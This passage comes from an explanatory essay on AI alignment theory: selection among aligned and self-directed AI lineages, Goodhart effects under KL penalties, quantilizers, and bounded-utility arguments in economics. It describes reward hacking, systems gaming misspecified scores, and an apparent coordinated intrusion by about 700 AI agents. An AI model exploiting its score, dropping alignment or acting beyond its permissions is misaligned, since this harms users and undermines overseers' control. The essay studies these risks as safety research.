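For example, suppose each generation has a 2 percent chance of a shock and alignment uses 10 percent of an instance's resources. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.35. In a shock, an aligned instance leaves one copy and a self-directed one leaves none. If shocks hit each instance independently, a large lineage would multiply each generation by its average number of copies per instance, which is 1.47 for self-directed instances and 1.34 for aligned ones, so selection would favour no alignment at all.

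When the whole lineage shares the shocks, the first one wipes out a fully self-directed lineage, which has only a 13 percent chance of lasting 100 generations. A lineage with 20 percent aligned instances shrinks to a fifth of its size in a shock, but in the long run it grows by about 41 percent per generation, compared with about 34 percent for a fully aligned lineage. Selection therefore favours keeping some aligned instances, even though this lowers the average number of copies, because long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of the growth factor, as in Kelly's bet.

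Harris's model has no such effect, because his equations divide each program's offspring in fixed proportions. A line in which 1 percent of offspring fail loses that 1 percent in every generation, never the whole line at once. If shocks instead hit a whole line at once, a line that failed completely in 1 percent of generations would have the same average growth in each generation but would eventually disappear.

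Lo and Zhao also show that the incentive to hedge can easily vanish. With the same 2 percent shocks and 10 percent cost, selection stops favouring any alignment once a lineage can restore itself about 20 percent as well as people can. Even if a lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours alignment only if people correctly restore aligned instances and leave out the others at least 85.5 percent of the time. If the number of instances grows while people's capacity to restore them stays fixed, each instance has less to gain from human help. People may also stop distinguishing aligned from unaligned instances, because judging them takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

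The hedge protects people only as long as lineages depend on their help. A shock that destroys a lineage's copies counts as an infinite loss in the logarithm, but a disaster for humans counts only if it also slows the lineage's growth. Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour an aligned share too low for the human population to survive. The model is theoretical and uses no measured shock rates or costs. It also assumes that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, but real instances may act together, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face in 2026.

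### Learning when mistakes are irreversible

A learning system could instead aim to maximise the chance of survival. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input in each round and either chooses an action or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

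Maximising a product of survival probabilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so one certain catastrophe outweighs any number of successes. But the product always lies between 0 and 1, so a one-in-a-million chance of a policy that is certain to fail lowers the agent's expected chance of survival by at most one millionth, whereas it would make the expected logarithm minus infinity. The agent therefore still has a reason to make catastrophe rarer, which it would not have if the loss were infinite.

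Most theories of learning require only that the *average* loss per round go to zero, which is too weak when mistakes are irreversible. If the probability of failure in round *t* is 0.01/*t*, the average risk per round goes to zero, but the system is certain to fail eventually. Plaut and colleagues instead require that the agent's *total* chance of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, go to zero as the planned number of rounds increases.

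In general, no agent can achieve this unless it keeps asking for help. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds has no information about most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and these risks accumulate. For example, if the agent guesses wrong 100,000 times and each mistake has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of survival is about 0.005 percent. A mentor who knows the safe action in every section would certainly survive.

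The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and similar inputs call for similar actions. It then asks the mentor when an input is far from anything it has asked about before, and otherwise acts on what it has learned. Its extra risk of catastrophe and the fraction of rounds in which it asks both go to zero. However, the guarantee improves slowly if inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the main factor in the bound on the extra risk takes about two million times as many rounds.

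An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to an agent that must also earn rewards when its actions can permanently close off options. They call the difficulty a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high rewards forever, another leads to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying them. If the agent has a mentor and the same kind of similarity holds between situations, its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

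*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and allows unlimited losses. In each round, the agent can follow its existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or do nothing and earn 0. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance from familiar inputs, and this distance is so heavy-tailed that its average is infinite. An agent that always acts in the first round, as many standard learning methods do, then has an infinite expected loss before learning anything.

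A cautious agent can avoid this by acting only within a trusted distance of familiar inputs, and only where its experience has not shown that acting is harmful. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best choices goes to zero if the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The agent has to know that its policy works on familiar inputs and that doing nothing is safe.

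An agent cannot rely on caution when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose it has 1,000 rounds, and every input is at a distance of 1,000. Acting might earn 1 each time or lose 999. If the agent never acts, it may give up 1,000 in total, but if it acts once to find out, it may lose 999. No method of learning avoids both risks. Repeated self-modification could put developers in the same position if each new system is less like anything they have tested.

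## Selecting by an imperfect score when errors or losses are heavy-tailed

Developers can rarely measure utility itself, so they train and select AI systems by a score that only partly tracks it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split such a proxy score into two parts:

score = utility + error.

An answer worth 3 points to a user might score 5 because it sounds confident, an error of 2 points. Selecting for high scores favours both useful answers and overrated ones. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

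Kwa and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models. People judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Because the reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, developers also penalise the first model for moving away from its starting point, the base model.

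### How a small divergence can hide a large change

The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the base model produces output *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the trained model with probability *P*(*x*), the divergence is

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. Changing a fair coin into one that lands heads 60 percent of the time gives a divergence of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats. The formula weights each logarithm by the new probability, so an output that is still rare adds little to the divergence even if it has become thousands of times more likely.

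Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. For any heavy-tailed starting distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small divergence from the first.

To prove this, we shift the scale so that the starting mean is 0. We then choose a threshold *t*, raise the total probability of all values above *t* to *c*/*t*, and scale down the rest so that probabilities still sum to 1. The values above *t* add at least (*c*/*t*) × *t* = *c* to the mean, and the rest contribute almost nothing when *t* is large. The divergence is at most about (*c*/*t*) × ln(1/*F*(*t*)), where *F*(*t*) is the starting probability of exceeding *t*. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence goes to zero as *t* increases. This holds for any *c*, so the new mean can be as large as we like. With a light tail such as *F*(*t*) = *e*⁻ᵗ,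 the logarithm equals *t* and the divergence stays near *c*.

Suppose a score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² for every *t* above 1, so its mean is 2. It then has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 1,000. Raising that chance to 1 percent lifts the mean by about 20, because scores above 1,000 average 2,000. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.01 ln(10,000) + 0.99 ln 0.99, or about 0.08 nats.

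| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it before | Chance after | New mean | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 22 | 0.082 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 2,002 | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 200,000 | 0.0031 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.001% | 20 million | 0.0004 |

In each row, the mean is about a hundred times higher than in the row before, and the divergence is smaller. This cannot happen with a light tail. For example, if the score exceeds *t* with probability *e*⁻ᵗ, a divergence of 0.082 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.46.

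Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by multiplying the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score. They also show that if utility is light-tailed, expected utility stays close to the base model's when the divergence from that model is close to zero. A model can then have a very high average score but almost no divergence from the base model and about the same expected utility.

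These results show that such a model exists, but training may not find it. If developers give the penalty a fixed weight, Kwa and colleagues expect both the score and the divergence to grow, possibly along with utility. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, where they think utility would probably end up near its starting value. Once rare errors supply most of the average score, a drop in the quality of ordinary answers lowers that average only slightly, while making the errors rarer lowers it a lot.

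### What "catastrophic" means here

Developers can also select by accepting only outputs that score at least *t*. Theorems 5 and 6 describe how expected utility changes as this threshold rises, assuming error and utility are independent.

In Theorem 5, the error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. If two such errors have a large sum, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of it. If utility also has a finite mean and a much lighter tail than the error, expected utility among accepted outputs returns to its average without selection as the threshold rises. In Theorem 6, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and utility has no upper limit. Expected utility among accepted outputs then grows without bound as the threshold rises.

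The difference also appears at moderate thresholds. Suppose utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two kinds of error, one that has the same normal distribution and one that exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*².

| Minimum score | Expected utility, normal error | Expected utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
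| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When a score is the sum of utility and a normally distributed error, a score of 100 most likely means that both are large, because an error of 50 with a utility of 50 is far more likely than an error of 100 alone. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the same score most likely comes from a single huge error, so it is almost no evidence of high utility.

"Catastrophic" in the paper's title therefore means that selection achieves nothing. Expected utility returns to its value before optimisation, which is 0 in this example, rather than falling towards minus infinity. A company that spent a year on training would have wasted its money, but its users would be no worse off than with the base model.

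A KL penalty also gives the favourable result when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. The best model under a penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of each output by *e* raised to its score divided by β. Because the score is the sum of error and utility, this factor splits into a part for each, and the utility part raises average utility by itself. If utility has the normal distribution above and β is 0.1, average utility rises from 0 to 10.

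Error and utility are probably not independent in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They found that reward scores were mostly light-tailed, yet earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that utility fell when training pushed such scores too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

Conditions weaker than independence may not be enough. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the score equals utility outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The score is unbiased at every level of utility and the errors are light-tailed, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say expected utility approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit should be 1, because mediocre outputs near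 the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to pass. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving expected utility.

### When the losses are heavy-tailed

The theorem about divergence holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, including the harm that outputs do. If losses are heavy-tailed under the base model, an arbitrarily small divergence from it allows an arbitrarily large expected loss. For example, suppose the loss from an output of the base model exceeds *x* dollars with probability 1/*x*², so that the expected loss is 2 dollars. The first table, read with losses in place of scores, shows that a divergence of 0.0004 nats allows an expected loss of 20 million dollars.

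The assurance that utility stays near its starting value requires light-tailed utility, so it does not apply when losses are heavy-tailed. Even then, the expected loss rises only if selection favours the harmful outputs. If the score is independent of the losses, the expected loss stays at 2 dollars however strongly developers select. The danger comes from outputs that score well and occasionally lose a great deal. A trading program that sells stocks short may show steady profits for years, and a developer who ranks programs by those profits will favour it over more cautious ones until the price of a stock jumps.

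A lower bound on utility restores a limit on the added expected loss, though a weak one. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of *D* nats can move at most √(*D*/2) of the total probability from some outcomes to others. If no loss exceeds one trillion dollars, a divergence of 0.01 nats can add at most about 7 percent of that, or 70 billion dollars, to the expected loss.

Developers could instead make the score light-tailed by clipping it to a fixed range, which Kwa and colleagues say prevents the failure they describe. But they point out that clipping removes information when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. If a trading program gets the same score for losing a thousand dollars as for losing a billion, the score does not favor avoiding the larger loss.

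### What the score leaves out

A score can also go wrong by omitting something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, such as production, safety and clean air. Resources are limited, and the score depends on only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the system could get a higher score by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes.

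This theorem assumes that every attribute has a minimum. To see what can happen without one, suppose an AI system running a factory divides its time between production and maintenance. Its score is the fraction of time spent on production, and the damage from neglected machines is 1 divided by the fraction spent on maintenance. Splitting the time equally gives a score of 0.5 and damage of 2. Spending 1 percent on maintenance gives a score of 0.99 and damage of 100, and spending one millionth gives a score of 0.999999 and damage of one million. As maintenance time approaches zero, the score approaches its maximum of 1 while utility falls without limit.

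A second theorem covers such cases in general. It assumes that, for a given level of utility *u*, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Among the possible states with utility of at least *u*, one has the highest score. If a missing attribute's minimum is low enough, the system can still raise the score from there by giving up some of that attribute. The highest scores therefore belong to states with utility below *u*. If the attribute has no minimum, this holds for every *u*, so optimisation eventually takes utility below any level.

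Every run of the factory ends badly, so this is a poor typical outcome, not the result of a heavy tail or rare event. It also happens only if the system can keep trading away the missing attribute. If the factory's machines stopped after a week without maintenance, production would fall too, and neglect would lower the score.

A score can also misdirect a system by rewarding an intermediate state as well as the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a score that is correct except that it gives one twentieth of the goal's reward to a state that is useful only for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more on average by staying in the intermediate state forever, and people never get what they wanted.

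Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system cannot lower utility if it leaves the missing attributes unchanged and the score values the others correctly. People can also guarantee improvement by replacing the score at regular intervals, provided the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with their reaction time. A wasteful system could destroy an enormous amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in score before anyone reacted, and the best policy against this worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

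### Capping how much likelier an outcome can become

A KL limit fails on heavy-tailed losses because the average logarithm of the probability ratio can stay small while the ratio for some outcomes becomes enormous. In the first row of the first table, scores above 1,000 become 10,000 times as likely. A stricter remedy is to cap the ratio itself. If no outcome becomes more than *c* times as likely, the expected loss grows by at most a factor of *c*, because each term in it does.

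Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, presented at a workshop in 2016, applies such a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the need for it with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. As defined in *when to use quantilization*, a *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions in a starting distribution by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.1, the actions in the top tenth become ten times as likely and the rest are never chosen. The expected loss is therefore at most ten times its value under the starting distribution, or 1/*q* times for any *q*. The divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, far more than in any row of the first table, but the guarantee holds even for heavy-tailed losses.

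The guarantee caps expected loss at a multiple of the starting distribution's expected loss, so it gives no protection if that loss is already infinite. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason for some confidence when a person's own actions serve as the starting distribution: a teacher may forget to penalise certain failures, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make. An action that the person would never take has a starting probability of zero, so it can never be selected. This protects against strange disasters but also excludes anything new.

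*Best-of-N selection* gives a similar guarantee. The developer draws *N* outputs from the starting distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can be selected only if it is among the *N* draws, so its probability rises by at most a factor of *N*. If *N* is 4, the expected loss at most quadruples.

The guarantee weakens quickly if each round starts from the last one's results. For example, a developer might train each new model to imitate its predecessor's selected outputs, then select among the new model's outputs. After ten rounds at *N* = 4, the allowed factor is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. If each model imitates perfectly, the ten rounds give the same result as choosing once among that many outputs of the original model.

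The shape of the loss distribution affects how close the expected loss comes to this limit. The next table shows the worst case, in which the most harmful outputs score highest. All four distributions start with an expected loss of 2 dollars.

| Losses under the starting distribution | After one best-of-4 round | After ten inherited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exceed *x* with probability *e* to the power −*x*/2 | $4.17 | $29 |
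| Exceed *x* with probability *e* to the power −√*x* | $5.76 | $210 |
| Exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*² | $3.66 | $1,815 |
| One in a million outputs loses $2 million | $8.00 | $1.3 million |
| Limit given by the cap | $8.00 | $2.1 million |

The rare catastrophe in the fourth row comes closest to the limit. This output originally appeared once in a million times. After five rounds, it still appears only about once in a thousand times, although the expected loss has already grown a thousandfold. After ten rounds, it appears about 65 percent of the time and is easy to notice.

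A developer can avoid the compounding by returning to the original distribution in every round, which keeps the expected loss per round to at most four times its starting value. Shrinking the cap each round also works. If the allowed factor in round *t* is 1 + 1/*t*², the product of the factors over all rounds is less than 3.7. But a cap limits the probability of good outcomes as much as bad ones, so an excellent design that starts with a probability of one in a million could never rise above 3.7 in a million. Selection by fitness over generations, as in Harris's model, has to exceed any such cap to converge, because it turns tiny shares into almost the whole population.

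### Penalties between the two

Some penalties, such as the *chi-squared divergence*, are stricter than KL divergence and looser than a cap on the largest ratio. The chi-squared divergence is the average of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) under the new distribution, minus 1. Because it averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, it rises sharply when rare outputs become much more likely. Between the first and second rows of the first table, KL divergence falls from 0.082 to 0.020, while chi-squared divergence rises from about 100 to about one million.

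If losses initially have finite variance, a limit on chi-squared divergence also limits the expected loss, which can rise by at most the initial standard deviation of the losses times the square root of the divergence. If losses exceed *x* dollars with probability 1/*x*³, their standard deviation is 0.87 dollars, so a divergence of 1 adds at most 87 cents. A KL limit doesn't bound the expected loss in this case. If the probability is 1/*x*² instead, the variance is infinite, and a chi-squared limit doesn't bound the expected loss either.

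Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee a minimum gain in utility. They assume only that the score and utility have a positive correlation *r* under a base policy, the behaviour that the system starts from. Measured in standard deviations under that policy,

gain in utility ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in score − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared divergence)].

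With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a gain of 0.9 in the score, utility rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. This guarantee also doesn't apply if utility has no finite variance.

In a simulation of diabetes treatment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a program that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. They therefore also penalised differences from the base policy in the situations that a program reaches, as well as in its actions. The score in this simulation put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true reward was −72,600, and optimising the score without a penalty lowered this to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions alone gave −73,400. Penalising both situations and actions gave −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared,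 so nearly all the improvement came from including the situations.

The researchers trained a language model and estimated its true reward with a larger reward model. The estimate was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. These are medians over five training runs, and the results with penalties use the best penalty weight the researchers tried. They support chi-squared as a modest improvement in ordinary performance, but five runs provide almost no information about rare losses.

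The *Rényi divergence* connects all of these measures through its order α. It becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. By Hölder's inequality, a bound on the divergence of order α also bounds the expected loss if losses raised to the power α/(α − 1) have a finite average at the start. Losses that exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*² therefore need an order above 2. Only a cap on the largest ratio bounds the expected loss for every loss with a finite mean.

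*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound on how much the average score can rise under a Rényi limit. The bound assumes that the probability of a score above *t* falls at least as fast as exp(−*t*^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This assumption covers some heavy tails, such as the one in the second row of the best-of-4 table, but excludes power laws like 1/*t*².

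In their main training experiment, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their sign. This preserved the ranking of outputs but gave the top-ranked ones far larger rewards. Under a KL penalty, scores from a second, stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as training continued. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. Part of this stability may come from tighter restraint, because every penalty had the same weight, and for a given change, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

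### How heavy the tails of reward models are

The theorems don't establish whether real scores have heavy tails. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences, each made of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The smaller model's scores were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, so the result was ambiguous. The researchers then used a Llama chat model to generate 16,000 more natural sequences of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for these were also approximately normal. They gave this result more weight because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random text.

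Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so unlikely under the chat model that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would diverge from that model by about 13 nats. The policy's average score would rise by less than 0.03. Picking the best of about 600,000 ordinary outputs from the chat model would produce the same divergence. The search covered only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they could not rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble.

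A sample of 16,000 outputs would still have a 98 percent chance of missing an enormous score that occurs once in a million outputs. The measurements also cover only the scores, not the errors in them or the harm that outputs do. If the scores are light-tailed, heavy-tailed errors are unlikely, because equally extreme utilities would have to cancel them out. Losses in use could still be heavy-tailed, because a reward model might give a faulty medical answer 2 points and a correct one 3, whether the fault leads to a headache or a death.

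Two years later, Zhang and colleagues still described widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They found heavier tails when they trained a language model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, which can produce nonsensical text with very high scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores was heavier than that of a normal distribution, and a Rényi penalty of order 4 brought it closer to normal. These scores come from a model already trained to exploit the reward model, whereas the theorems concern the tail under the starting model. The experiment does show that training can find extreme errors even in a reward model whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary text.

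## Arguments over whether utility has a lower bound

A lower bound on utility would limit all the expected losses calculated so far, so the claim about catastrophe depends on whether utility has one. "No lower bound" can describe three different situations, and the formal results don't all require the same one.

In the most extreme case, a single outcome has a utility of minus infinity. Harris's logarithmic example requires such an infinite loss, but not growing losses or a heavy tail.

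Losses can also be unlimited even though each one is finite, as they are for a short seller. The utility −1/*f* in the worked example allows losses of this kind. The theorem that a tiny KL divergence allows an arbitrarily large expected loss also holds only if losses are unlimited.

Finally, losses can grow as AI systems become more powerful. A program that manages a country's payments can do far more damage than a predecessor that managed one company's invoices. Each generation's worst possible loss is then finite but rises over time. In the worked example, expected utility diverges only if losses keep growing by more than 12.4 percent per generation forever. If fitness has no ceiling, failing programs can remain a large share of the population, and Harris notes that their average utility may become arbitrarily negative. Expected utility then diverges if losses grow without limit, however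 slowly.

### Why expected-utility theory excludes infinite losses

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is continuity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then she must also prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, provided C is unlikely enough.

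Suppose A is saving 10 dollars, B is saving nothing and C is dying. Someone who drives across town to save 10 dollars accepts a tiny chance of a fatal accident, so her preferences satisfy the axiom. If death were worth minus infinity to her, any chance of it, however small, would make the trip infinitely bad.

A person could reject continuity and still choose consistently. She could always pick the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and compare other consequences only to break ties. But she would then have to turn down a cure for cancer if it raised the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion.

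A gamble can violate continuity even if each of its outcomes is finite. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, show this for a gamble with infinite expected utility, and the same argument works for one with an expected utility of minus infinity. Suppose X is such a gamble, and a person prefers Y to Z, both of which have finite expected utility. Adding even a one-in-a-trillion chance of X to Y makes Y worse than Z, so X has the same effect as an infinite loss. To avoid this, the theory must either exclude such gambles or put a bound on utility.

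The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function, one can construct a gamble with an infinite expected gain or loss. If utility has no floor, we can pick outcomes worse than −2, −4, −8 and so on, and give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, cites this as proof that only a bounded utility function can rank every possible gamble.

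Menger was not satisfied with bounded utility as an answer to the St. Petersburg paradox. According to Arrow and Priebsch, he suspected instead that people underestimate small probabilities. They also report that Leonard Savage, who extended expected-utility theory to cases without known probabilities, wrote in 1954 that assuming bounded utility would bring "a certain mathematical awkwardness". He apparently had not noticed that his own axioms already implied that utility is bounded, and he added this in a footnote to the second edition.

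Kenneth Arrow found in 1974 that a weaker condition is enough if people consider only gambles with a finite expected payoff. Millner reports that expected utility is then finite whenever utility rises with the payoff, has a floor, and is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. A concave curve never rises above its tangent lines, so expected utility can't be infinitely high when the expected payoff is finite, and the floor prevents it from being infinitely low. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) describes bounded utility as a standard requirement, citing Arrow.

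These arguments concern what a theory of choice needs to rank every gamble. They provide no evidence about how much damage an AI system could do. They also don't rule out losses that grow from one generation to the next, because the worst loss in each generation is finite and expected-utility theory can evaluate it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Menger's gamble is artificial, but an infinite expected loss can also result from standard economic assumptions and limited data. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with climate change as his main example. He called the result the dismal theorem.

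The theorem starts with a utility function that economists often use. If *C* is consumption, with today's level set to 1, then

*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where γ measures aversion to risk. At γ = 1, the formula becomes the logarithm. This function has constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person feels the same about a gamble over a given percentage of her consumption whether she is rich or poor. With γ = 2, a value that Weitzman considers plausible, utility is −1/*C*. Halving consumption from 1 to 1/2 lowers utility by 1, the next halving lowers it by 2, and the one after that by 4. The functions log *f* and −1/*f* in the worked example have the same form, with fitness in place of consumption.

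Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known mean but an unknown standard deviation. A forecaster estimates the standard deviation from *n* observations, which make a very large standard deviation unlikely but never rule it out. She therefore has to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a Student *t*-distribution, whose tails are much heavier than a bell curve's.

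For example, with 10 observations and no earlier information about the standard deviation, the probability of a result more than five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the probability would be 1 in 3.5 million. At ten standard deviations, the two probabilities are about 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 10²³.

Combining these two steps gives the theorem. If log consumption falls by *y*, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like *e* to the power γ*y*. The probability density of such a fall shrinks only like a power of *y*, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, however large the finite sample.

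Weitzman states the theorem for this marginal value. When γ is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity. When γ = 1, the marginal value is still infinite, but expected utility is the average of log consumption, which is finite once there are at least two observations. No outcome is infinitely bad, because consumption never reaches zero in the calculation. The theorem depends on losses being unlimited.

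More data can move the source of the infinity to absurdly low levels of consumption. Suppose γ is 2, the mean of log consumption is zero, and its estimated standard deviation is 0.1. With 10 observations, lower levels of consumption contribute less and less down to 0.4 percent of today's level, below which their contribution grows without limit. With 100 observations, the contribution starts to grow only at about 10⁻²² of today's level. If the world now consumes $100 trillion a year, that is about a millionth of a cent a year for the whole world.

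Weitzman therefore adds a floor on consumption, below which people die, and ties it to λ, which measures how much they would pay to avoid death or the end of civilisation. If λ is 100, they would give up 0.1 percent of their consumption to remove a one-in-100,000 risk. Estimates of what people pay to reduce risks to their own lives suggest that λ is about 100, but he thinks it is probably much higher for the end of civilisation. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), and people would give up a fraction λ*q*/(1 + λ*q*) of their consumption to remove a catastrophe of probability *q*. The table uses a probability of 0.5 percent.

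| λ | Floor as a share of today's consumption | Consumption people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The second row is Weitzman's example, and the other two follow from the same formula. Every answer is finite, but someone who doesn't know whether λ is 100 or 10,000 can't tell whether to spend a third of everything or almost all of it. Weitzman considers this dependence on the floor the real problem, because a bound only replaces the infinity with a large unknown number.

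In both Weitzman's model and Harris's, the result depends on whether the floor is set before or after the amount of data or the number of generations. With any fixed floor, Weitzman's answer converges to the correct value as data accumulate, and expected utility in Harris's selection model converges as generations pass. But for any fixed amount of data, or any generation that still contains failing programs, a low enough floor makes the expected loss as large as we like.

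Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes whose worst cases are comparable to that of climate change. He considers climate change more worrying than the others, though he admits that this may be little more than "raw intuition". He worries less about asteroids because people know enough about their orbits and past collisions to estimate the risk. By that reasoning, the risk from newly designed AI systems is harder to estimate, because they have no comparable record.

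### What the replies change

Some critics question the probabilities. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The result does depend on the shape of the tail. Suppose utility is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption relative to today's level. If *C* falls below any fraction *c* with probability *c*, expected utility is minus infinity. If the probability is *c*² instead, expected utility is −2.

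Millner also doubts that a lack of knowledge must produce a heavy tail. Weitzman represents ignorance of the standard deviation by a starting distribution that does not depend on the units of measurement. Another common method starts from an exponential distribution and produces a thin tail. The critics are right that the dismal theorem depends on a debatable statistical choice.

Other critics accept the infinite marginal value but deny that it has much effect on policy. Suppose future consumption will equal today's, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it will be zero. With utility −1/*C*, the first cent saved for the future is infinitely valuable. But if the savings are certain to survive, society should save only about 0.6 percent of its consumption, because even a small reserve removes most of the danger. Larry Karp, and separately John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, used this kind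 of argument in 2009 to conclude that the theorem is little help in deciding how much to spend.

Millner replies that nobody can guarantee that savings will survive a climate catastrophe. If they might be lost, expected utility can remain minus infinity whatever society spends. He works out when this happens in a model where the probability density of *T* degrees of warming falls like 1/*T*² and spending does not make it fall faster. If consumption also falls like 1/*T*² at high temperatures, as in a climate model by Nordhaus, expected utility is finite only if γ is below 1.5. With a steeper damage estimate by Weitzman, γ must be below 1.15. The same objection applies to AI, since a reserve of computing power or money cannot protect against a system that can destroy it.

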